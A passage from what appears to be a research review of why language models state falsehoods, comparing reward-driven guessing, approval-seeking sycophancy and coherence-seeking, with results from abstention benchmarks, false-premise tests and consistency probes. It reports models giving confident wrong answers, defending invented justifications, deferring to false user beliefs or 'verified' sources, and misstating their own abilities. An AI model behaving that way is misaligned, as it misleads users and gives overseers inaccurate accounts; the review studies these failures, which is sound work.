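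The researchers then used reinforcement learning with two rewards, neither based on anyone's approval, that differed only in the score for abstaining. Under both, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3. Abstaining scored −3 under the first reward and 0 under the second. A random guess among four options has an expected score of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became unfamiliar, the model trained with the first reward guessed and the other abstained.

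Reward models can make blind guesses too. Kang and colleagues trained some to judge whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model came to score unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. When all were incorrect, it did the reverse. The first kind of reward model is misspecified and would reward a policy for inventing obscure details, even if every training label was accurate and no rater favored flattery or a confident tone. Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of biographies and plot summaries more when the reward model was designed to avoid such overestimates.

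### Lost abstention under checkable rewards

Developers often train models to reason using problems whose answers a program can check, so no rater is needed. But the usual reward is one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know", which favours guessing.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models in this way on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on questions with no determinate answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. One question asks which number was erased from a set of consecutive positive integers if the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem said that the numbers start at 1, which makes the answer 7. Without that detail, 21 and 37 also fit. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered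 37.

Abstention fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three ended at 1% or less on the same test. Two of the four were pretrained models that had not been tuned as assistants, so the loss did not depend on earlier preference training. But the models had rarely abstained to begin with. The researchers also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so they would have missed doubt expressed in other words.

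Larger models show a similar pattern. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One asks for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they came from, and gave definite answers even where their written reasoning expressed doubt. Letting them reason for longer improved accuracy but generally made abstention worse. Both models learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so this result alone does not show that the reward caused the problem.

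Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of training. Training as a whole made it more accurate and more likely to abstain than the pretrained model, except on questions that lacked necessary context. The stage with checkable rewards, which came after preference training, reduced abstention. This is evidence against the view that rewarding approval is the main cause.

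Ignorance does not fully explain these failures. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but their output often does not reflect this. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) improved abstention by adding a reward for it, so the failure to abstain seems to be reversible.

### The case for blaming rewarded confidence

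*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) blames RLHF. It argues that raters prefer polished, complete replies and mark down admissions of doubt, so the model learns to sound as if it knows. In one of the paper's examples, a commercial model tells a user the exact time in Tokyo, then admits when challenged that it can't access the time. DeVilling describes the result as indifference to truth, built into a reward in which "truth carries no gradient".

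That last claim is too strong. Good reward models usually rank accurate answers first, so their scores do carry information about truth. The paper is a philosophical argument without a new experiment, and its examples come from products that had been through every stage of training. One example is a poor illustration, because the user asks for code that uses a "hypothetical" library and the assistant writes some. The claim about doubt has better support, since reward models do tend to give lower scores to hedged answers.

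DeVilling also distinguishes calibration from the way a model expresses itself. A model with perfectly calibrated probabilities still gives readers no warning of its errors if it states every answer without hedging. Kalai and colleagues mainly explain why a model produces the wrong date instead of abstaining, while DeVilling is more concerned with why it sounds certain.

The explanations make different predictions about a model that has had no preference training.

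| Proposed cause | What to expect before preference training |
|---|---|
| Fitting text with many rare facts | Frequent errors on rare facts, few on common ones, and probabilities that match the model's accuracy |
| Right-or-wrong grading | Less abstention as soon as developers train or select the model on such scores |
| Unfamiliar fine-tuning examples | Guesses that resemble the answers to those examples, once supervised fine-tuning is complete |
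| Rewarded confidence | Few confident falsehoods, or at least more expressions of doubt than after preference training |

The strong form of the last prediction is wrong, because GPT-3 had no preference training and was still less truthful than InstructGPT. The weaker form, that preference training removes doubts the model would otherwise have expressed, is still plausible. But a pretrained model may not express much doubt either. An obituary gives a date of birth without adding "I think", and a model that imitates obituaries will do the same. A user would see the model's uncertainty only by asking repeatedly and getting different dates.

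### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models in February 2026 with default settings and no mention of a penalty. The table gives shares of all questions. The error rates are the difference between two published scores, accuracy and accuracy minus errors, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
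| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but made far fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok 4, because it declined a third of the questions. When told that errors carried no penalty, it got 46% right. Kalai and colleagues also told the models that they would lose the equivalent of three or nine points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more but remained overconfident. All four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

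Developers have since replaced all four models, and published rates for newer ones need careful reading. The blog Live in the Future quotes figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, giving GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. The second figure is a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it implies that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer about 6%. On the same measure, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50%.

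*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models in May 2026, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. It used 142 factual questions, each asked in a clear form and in a form that left out what the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

| Outcome, averaged over five models | Clear question | Key detail missing |
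|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The models almost never abstained on clear questions, although they got more than a third of them wrong. When a question left out a needed detail, they asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered, usually without saying that they had made an assumption. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct for a different chief.

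Specialist questions had a higher error rate than general ones (57.4% against 34.0%). This gap is weak evidence that rare facts cause more errors, because more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

Most of the wrong answers (75.3%) contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges were more common in wrong answers than in right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but the absence of a hedge was a poor sign of accuracy, since 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and used the lowest available reasoning settings. Both choices may have made the models hedge less.

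Sadi and colleagues tested whether models mostly guess without their wording showing that they are guessing, as the guessing incentive would predict. The results fit that prediction, but they fit DeVilling's account equally well. All five models tested were finished models, and either a grader that gives no credit for abstaining or a rater who dislikes hesitation would push a model towards an unhedged guess.

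## Preferring answers that fit together over answers that are true

Most text is internally consistent. An article that wrongly places the Java Trench in the Pacific rarely places it in the Indian Ocean two sentences later. A model that has learned this pattern in pretraining may follow a false statement with others that fit it, whether the false statement came from the user, the model's own earlier text or a document in the prompt. A false answer can also fit claims that were common in the training data but appear nowhere in the conversation.

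### A false premise from the user

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and tested models with five requests about each. The first request was neutral, the second hinted that the user believed the claim, and the third assumed it was true. The fourth asked for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one with evidence. The model has the same knowledge each time, so any change in its verdict must come from the wording.

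Models supported false claims more often as the wording became more insistent. Even with reasoning switched on, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the fifth level of insistence. A neutral reply counted as a failure. The last two levels are harder to interpret because a model that writes the article may only be following an instruction.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but not always because the models judged claims better. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims rose from 54.7% to 67.2%, while its accuracy on true ones fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. Part of its gain may therefore come from disagreeing more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested models available in December 2025, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

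### Defending an earlier mistake

Models also build on their own errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said it isn't.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A model can do only limited computation before each token, too little to test whether a large number is prime. Its first word is therefore partly a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it.

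Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 questions, about prime numbers, US senators and airline connections. In separate conversations, they then asked each model about the false claims it had made to justify wrong answers. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. For the primes and the flights, the right reply to these follow-up questions was always "no", so a general bias towards "no" could have inflated the figures.

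Asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it made a false claim that it could separately recognise as false. Current models usually reason before answering, so they would probably no longer make these errors on these particular questions.

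An early error can still spread within the reasoning itself. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two open reasoning models had supported false claims. The reasoning expressed doubt in 57% of them. In 82% of those cases, the model then made small errors while assembling evidence and built on them until it reached a confident conclusion. The researchers suggest that models backtrack less in factual reasoning than in mathematics because there are fewer signs that a step was wrong. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they did not ask the models about each error separately, so ignorance could explain some of the errors.

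### A document that contradicts stored knowledge

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that models answered correctly and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. Seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4, switched to the wrong answer on 45% to 88% of these questions; Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion had less effect than a "verified" one, and a factual note in the same format that endorsed no answer changed at most 2.9% of answers.

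Deferring to a document is often sensible, because it may be more recent than the training data. A model that ignored search results would repeat outdated facts. The mistake here is giving so much weight to a bare assertion because it includes the word "verified". The notes were only a sentence long, so models might respond differently to a full article whose evidence they could assess.

The researchers also tested prompts in which the user said, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong answer. Most models deferred more to the source than to the user. To find out whether the two kinds of deference work the same way internally, Kumar and Chopra compared each model's activations with and without the false endorsement. This gave one direction for sources and another for users. They could remove these directions by the same kind of subtraction Fein and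 colleagues used to correct reward models.

| Direction removed from Qwen3.5 | Change in agreement with a false source | Change in agreement with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −70 points | −17 points |
| User | −11 points | −42 points |

Two other open models showed the same pattern, so the two kinds of deference overlap but are largely separate. Training a model to defer less to users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept a false search result. The researchers could not separate the effects in a fourth model, OLMo-2.

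### Claims that the training data repeats

Some false claims appear in text more often than their corrections. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical paper on hallucination, cites research showing this for the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. A model trained to predict text will tend to repeat such myths. GPT-3 repeated them in its answers to many TruthfulQA questions before anyone had trained it for human approval.

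Such an error counts as coherence-seeking only if the model could have given the right answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models often could. The researchers gave a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters possible answers to TruthfulQA questions and asked whether each was true. Pretrained models were often no better than chance at such tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on labels it had generated itself, without telling it which were correct. It classified 90.9% of new answers correctly, compared with 92.0% when trained on the true labels.

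The model must already have contained most of the information needed to tell the misconceptions from the facts. It might have memorised some of the answers, since TruthfulQA came out years before Llama 3.1, but nobody outside Meta can inspect the training data to check.

### Kelly's case for coherence

In *AIs Want to Be Honest*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that coherence should draw models towards the truth. Scientists accept a new fact only if it fits with everything else they hold to be true, so true claims form a web in which each supports the others. Every map, textbook and novel that treats London as the capital of England strengthens that fact, which then helps a model to weigh other claims. A falsehood conflicts with some part of the web, so a model trained on all of it should assign the falsehood a lower probability.

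As evidence, Kelly reports that Claude describes correct answers as more complete and satisfying. This is weak support, because a model trained on human writing could describe answers this way whatever happens inside it. Kelly also concedes that the pull is towards consensus, and that making models honest took deliberate work by engineers and philosophers. An honest chat model is therefore poor evidence that its training data alone made it honest.

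The classic objection is that many incompatible systems are each coherent. *Language Without Propositions* quotes Bertrand Russell's example of a novel, which can be consistent without being true. Geocentrism, which one of Kelly's readers raises in a comment, was also coherent. Kelly can reply that a claim has to fit with everything, not just with the rest of one story. A flat Earth would conflict with time zones, shipping routes and satellite photographs. But many facts have few connections to other facts. Placing the Java Trench in the Pacific would contradict some geology and a few maps, and getting a stranger's birthday wrong would contradict almost nothing.

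For isolated facts like these, coherence mostly means agreement between sources, and agreement is evidence only under certain conditions. Suppose two sources give the same birthday for someone. If each source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the 364 wrong dates at random, the probability that the shared date is right is

r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/364)

With r = 10%, this is 82%. Two unreliable sources that agree can be convincing because they would rarely pick the same wrong date. The result changes if one copied the other, neither knew anything, or both share a misconception.

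| What the two sources are like | Probability that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right about 10% of birthdays | 82% |
| The same, but the second copied the first | 10% |
| Both pick a birthday at random | 0.3% |
| Independent, each right 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question | 16% |

The last row assumes that both answers start out equally likely. If most people wrongly believe that muscle turns into fat, the row describes that kind of question. A reader who simply counted ten independent sources agreeing on the myth would think it nearly certain. Kelly's argument therefore works best for facts that many people checked for themselves, and worst for popular errors and for claims that websites copy from one another. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) goes further, arguing that where facts are hard to observe, more coherent explanations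 tend to be less grounded in those facts.

### Using consistency to find correct answers

Researchers have tried to put the connection between coherence and truth to practical use. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's answers in its internal activations. The researchers complete each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", then train a small probe to turn the activations for the two versions into probabilities of being true, p₁ and p₂. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. It only has to minimise

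(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for the models' tendency to favour one option. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. UnifiedQA apparently continued the pattern of wrong answers despite having information about the right ones, which is consistent with coherence-seeking.

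But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any feature that divides the questions into two groups, not just truth, can satisfy the test perfectly. If a probe sets p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 for questions in one group and does the reverse for the other, both terms are zero, whatever the groups are.

The researchers confirmed that this happens in practice. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many of the probes learned to detect the word and classified the reviews no better than chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

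Wen and colleagues tried to overcome this problem with internal coherence maximization, the method behind the TruthfulQA result. It starts with eight randomly labelled examples, then adds and revises labels one at a time to raise

α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The model calculates the probability of each label after seeing all the other examples with their labels, so a high score means that the labels seem to follow a single rule. The penalty for contradictions prevents trivial solutions such as marking everything true. The search always accepts a change that raises the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it to escape from a poor start.

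The newer method scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. When judging solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 77.0%, close to the 78.1% achieved by training on true labels. The method fails when the model has no reason to think of the intended rule. In a test using pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing.

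It would be more worrying if the model found a different rule that fit the labels just as well. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The accuracy of most consistency-based and related methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than five. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The researchers tested a substitute for internal coherence maximization that needs less compute, so the original method might do better.

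#### When coherence should work

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. The most probable set may not consist of the most probable individual answers. In one example, a model gives a 30% chance that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, get 17.5% each.

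Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair. But mustard has a 35% chance of being right for burgers and ketchup has a 35% chance for fries, while mayonnaise has a 30% chance for each. Guessing mustard and ketchup gives 0.7 correct answers on average, compared with 0.6 for guessing mayonnaise twice. Maximising coherence can therefore reduce accuracy even when the model's probabilities are perfect.

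The theory also includes a guarantee. Suppose developers have correct labels for N examples and choose answers that match those labels while remaining coherent. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2b + log₂ e

Here b is the number of bits needed to describe all the true answers using the model's probabilities, so it is small when the model already gives those answers high probability. With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 1%, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if b = 100 and 55% if b = 500. Coherence therefore helps most where pretraining has already made the truth probable, and the guarantee is weakest where the model has learned a misconception. Qiu and colleagues also conjecture that coherence will work without a separate check against labels.

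They reply to the worry about coherent conspiracy theories much as Kelly might. A pretrained model has learned much that contradicts such theories, so they should score poorly. They leave open whether this information is enough to single out the truth.

One of their experiments supports the idea that falsehoods fit together badly. GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately wrong but convincing solutions to groups of related mathematics problems. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each one separately. But reading one deceptive solution helped it less in predicting the others, so a measure of coherence identified the honest ones. GPT-5 was instructed to make these errors, and errors that arise naturally may be more consistent.

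In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly answered 100 grade-school mathematics problems, using its answers to the other problems as examples. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. Some early trials collapsed, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation towards coherent but poor answers. They prevented most of these collapses by sampling half of the new answers as the model would have at the start, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point.

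They also report that preference training weakens the link between coherence and truthfulness. But they measured truthfulness by a chat model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which comes from users' votes. The result is therefore about approval and can't show that preference training made coherence a worse guide to the facts.

### Coherence between words or between claims

Kelly's argument depends on language models representing claims, because true claims can support one another only inside a system that does. *Language Without Propositions* argues that language models represent tokens and their relations instead. On this view, "The Java Trench is in the Pacific" would be a likely sequence of words that the model could not mark as false. A model's text can be coherent in the sense that its words usually go together, but the model cannot check whether one claim contradicts another.

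The paper distinguishes this problem from unreliable training data. It considers cleaner data an insufficient remedy because a model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their words into a false one. Its best evidence comes from attempts to edit individual facts. In one experiment it cites, researchers corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to Windhoek, and the model became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If the model had stored the two facts as separate propositions, changing one should not have affected the other.

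The paper concludes that truth and falsity cannot constrain what current models write in the way factual discourse requires. This is hard to accept without qualification, because GPT-4 could reject most of its own false justifications when shown them separately, and probes trained with correct labels recovered many right answers from activations. The probes might partly be detecting features that only correlate with truth, but a model with no information about truth would fail both tests.

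A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. The paper counts something as a proposition only if, among other things, a developer could find it and change it independently of everything else. A model may contain information about whether a claim is true without storing that information in this form. As a remedy, the paper proposes building atomic propositions into a model's basic vectors, but does not test this.

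### Why agreeing with a user can have both causes

Agreeing that the Java Trench is in the Pacific both keeps the text consistent and gives the user the answer they seem to expect, so either cause could explain the error. In other cases, only one is likely. GPT-4 had no user's opinion to flatter when it invented factors of 9677, so consistency is the likely explanation. The shopping assistant described earlier contradicted the product list in its prompt to tell customers what they wanted to hear, and staying consistent with the prompt would have made it more accurate.

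Errors that come from seeking coherence are harder to distinguish from errors that come from seeking approval when raters value consistency. Raters might mark down a reply that reverses an earlier answer, or reward one that follows a supplied document without checking whether the document is right. Preference training would then strengthen a habit that began in pretraining, and errors that seem to come only from seeking coherence could be more common partly because raters rewarded consistency.

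The two causes can also reinforce each other. As in the earlier example of a reward tilt, moderate optimisation pressure increases agreement far more in a model that already agrees fairly often than in one that almost always corrects the user. The reward's effect therefore depends partly on tendencies from pretraining.

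## Measurements that tell the causes apart

Rewording a question can show that a model has the right answer, but it can't distinguish approval-seeking from coherence-seeking. To tell them apart, researchers have to hold the falsehood fixed and vary whether anyone would be pleased to hear it. Six tests, run on the same questions, would cover the main possibilities. Researchers have tried nearly all of them, but mostly in separate studies.

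### Six tests on the same questions

The battery begins with neutral questions, such as which ocean contains the Java Trench, each asked in several wordings and several times per wording. Researchers count the answers as the model's elicited belief only if they agree. If they vary, the model has no settled belief for a user to override. Researchers who skip this step may recommend the wrong fix. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers, of which 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge. In most of those, the researchers had never checked whether the error disappeared under another phrasing, instruction or decoding setting.

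A single neutral question isn't enough to tell flattery from random error. Suppose a model names the wrong ocean 20% of the time whatever the prompt. If it happens to err just after a user mentions the Pacific, it will probably answer one neutral question correctly, and the error will look like flattery. Even with six neutral questions, it would answer all of them correctly 26% of the time.

The next test puts the question inside an ordinary request, such as one for a documentary script about Indonesia, and the user offers no opinion. This checks whether a model that answers correctly in a quiz also gets the fact right in normal use.

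Then the user states the false belief ("I think it's the Pacific"). A bare "Are you sure?" after a correct answer needs a separate test, because Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that the two kinds of pressure work through largely different components in small chat models.

The fourth test attributes the same falsehood to a friend, a document in the prompt, or an earlier reply that the researchers wrote in the model's name, instead of to the user. The user shows no preference, so the model would not please anyone by agreeing. Some items should instead offer a true answer to a question the model gets wrong. Otherwise a model that ignored all new information would get a perfect score.

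In the fifth test, the prompt tells the model that "I don't know" scores better than a wrong answer. A right answer might earn one point, abstaining none, and a wrong answer minus three. The grader also has to consider what the model could have known. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) takes this approach, and some of its questions ask for a value that is missing from a supplied document.

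Finally, researchers repeat all the tests on versions of the model saved before and after preference training. Without this comparison, the tests can describe an error but can't show that rewarding approval caused it.

| Test | Factuality deficit | Approval-seeking | Coherence-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | Wrong or inconsistent | Right | Right |
| Ordinary request, no opinion | Wrong or inconsistent | Right, perhaps with doubts left out | Right, unless the text already contains an error |
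| User states the false belief | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Same falsehood from a neutral source | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Credit for abstaining | More abstention, if the model can tell that it is guessing | More admitted doubt, if hiding it had earned approval | Little change |
| After preference training, compared with before | Little change | More errors when the user holds the belief, but not when a neutral source states it | Little change |

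These predictions assume a single cause. If raters also rewarded replies that followed documents, preference training would increase errors from neutral sources too. Credit for abstaining is also a cue that accuracy matters, which may reduce false agreement whatever its cause.

### Crossing approval with context

A user who writes "I think it's the Pacific" shows which answer would please them and also puts a false statement into the text. The key experiment varies these two factors separately.

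| | The false answer fits the prompt | The false answer conflicts with the prompt, or nothing supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **It would please the user** | "I think it's the Pacific." | The user's quiz team wins if the answer is the Pacific, but the prompt includes an atlas entry that names the Indian Ocean. |
| **It would please nobody** | A magazine article in the prompt says the Pacific, and the user has no preference. | A neutral question |

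Suppose the model is wrong 40% of the time when the false answer both pleases the user and fits the prompt, 20% when it only pleases, 15% when it only fits, and 5% when it does neither. Pleasing the user then adds 25 percentage points to the error rate when the false answer fits the prompt and 15 when it doesn't, an average of 20. Fitting the prompt adds 20 points when the answer pleases the user and 10 when it doesn't, an average of 15. If the effects were additive, pleasing the user would add the same amount whether or not the answer fit the prompt, so the ten-point difference means that each effect strengthens the other.

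The quiz team is a useful case because a user's wish gives the model no reason to reconsider, whereas a user's belief gives it some. The shopping assistant described earlier faced the same conflict between its prompt and the customer's wishes.

### Sorting a hundred wrong answers

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to users who have stated false beliefs, and researchers run the other tests on the same questions. The counts are invented.

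| Result | Answers | Likely diagnosis | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong however the question is asked | 60 | Factuality deficit | The model has the information but can't produce it |
| Wrong only when the user holds the belief | 25 | Approval-seeking | The model treats a user's word as stronger evidence |
| Also wrong when a neutral source states the falsehood | 15 | Coherence-seeking | The model reasonably trusts the source, or raters rewarded consistency |

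At face value, a reward that stopped favouring agreement would correct about 25 of these errors. The other 75 would mostly remain, although a different reward might teach the model to abstain on some of the 60 questions it can't answer. These shares apply only to users with false beliefs. Fewer users say anything false when they ask ordinary questions, so factuality deficits would make up a larger share of the errors there.

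The split between 25 and 15 also depends on which neutral source is used. A friend's guess would reproduce few of the errors and a textbook would reproduce many, so the same model might split 35 and 5 with the friend and 5 and 35 with the textbook. The comparison is fair only if the source seems about as reliable as the user.

Testing a version of the model from before preference training would help explain the 25 errors caused by the user's belief alone. Suppose that in the earlier version the user's belief alone caused 8 errors on these questions and the neutral source caused 14. Preference training would then seem to have added 17 errors that depend on the user and only one that doesn't. But this comparison exaggerates the change, because the researchers chose questions that the finished model got wrong, and any other version would probably do better on them. Choosing the questions in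 advance avoids this problem. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 exam questions that all their models answered correctly before anyone challenged the answers.

### The same falsehood from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran the closest published experiment to the crossed design, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira also co-wrote the analysis of reward tilt.) They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They then added one sentence endorsing a wrong option that another language model had judged plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend or stranger, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

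Every kind of source changed some answers. Experts, reference works and the lookup tool changed them much more often than the user did, and the user changed them more often than the friend or stranger. Models also followed a source more when they were told it was right 90% of the time than when they were told 50% or 20%. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the professor's. Credentials may count for less when users claim to have them, since *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated level of expertise had a negligible effect on earlier models.

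Much of what looks like flattery is therefore a response to information in the prompt, whatever its source. Only the difference between the effects of the user's guess and a friend's guess could reflect approval-seeking. That difference could also arise because a user who relays a friend's guess without endorsing it gives the model a weaker reason to change its answer.

Shapira and colleagues also varied who would see the answer. In one condition, the prompt said the user would see the model's reply and could respond. In the other, it said only a private grader would see the reply. Both prompts said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted answers by similar amounts in the two conditions. The models could distinguish the conditions, since they answered questions about the difference correctly and used it in a side task where the best choice depended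 on whether the user would receive the reply.

This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience. It is weaker evidence against approval-seeking, which here means that rewarding approval made agreement more likely. A model could learn to agree from raters' approval and keep agreeing without an audience. Only a comparison with an earlier version of the model could rule that out.

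A low rate of agreement with users can reflect resistance to suggestions in general rather than less sycophancy. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Instructions to resist users also made models less receptive to good sources.

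To find out whether the two kinds of deference share internal mechanisms, the researchers looked for the weights in two small open models that most supported agreement with users. Setting 1,000 of these weights to zero, out of billions, reduced false agreement and left general abilities largely intact. It also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from outside sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two mechanisms therefore overlap but are not identical. The separate directions that Kumar and Chopra found for users and "verified" sources, described earlier, are consistent with this.

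### Finding out what a model knows

When we diagnose a factuality deficit, we assume that a model's answers to neutral questions show what it knows. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to check this assumption. They asked each question six times, as in the Java Trench experiment described earlier. Three pretrained models answered most questions correctly either every time or not at all. On TriviaQA, for example, the models answered about 66% of questions correctly every time and about 30% never, with under 4% in between. The researchers then changed the prompts to induce errors on the questions the models knew.

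For the check, they calculated the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers and added it to the model's activations as it answered. This technique, called steering, supplies no facts, so it should help only if the model already has them. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The two groups therefore differ, but steering left most errors in both uncorrected, so it can't identify the cause of an individual error.

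Two models rarely made errors on the same questions, even when both knew the answers. The same model also made different errors with different prompts. Researchers therefore need to build a separate set of questions for each model and use more than one prompt.

#### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Six attempts can miss knowledge that is hard to retrieve. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by comparing right answers with wrong ones:

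K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The score can be computed from the model's output, for example as the probability that it generates the answer, or that it generates "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe of the model's internal activations. If the probe gives a higher K than any output-based score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

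One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The researchers compared each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones, for a total of eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them got three pairs right, ranking them by asking the model to verify each one got five right, and ranking them with the probe got all eight right.

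Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's K averaged 40% higher in relative terms than the best measure of the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, where asking the model to verify answers worked well. For 56% of the questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was correct. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the true answer did not appear in the samples.

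By this measure, about one in six of the questions for which no sampled answer was correct involved hidden knowledge. If the rate carried over to the invented example, about 10 of the 60 apparent factuality deficits would be failures of retrieval. Rewarding a model for pleasing people does not cause these errors, and training it on more facts may not fix them. The figure is very rough because the questions covered only spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it, so some researchers would hesitate to call this knowledge.

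#### Consistent and inconsistent errors

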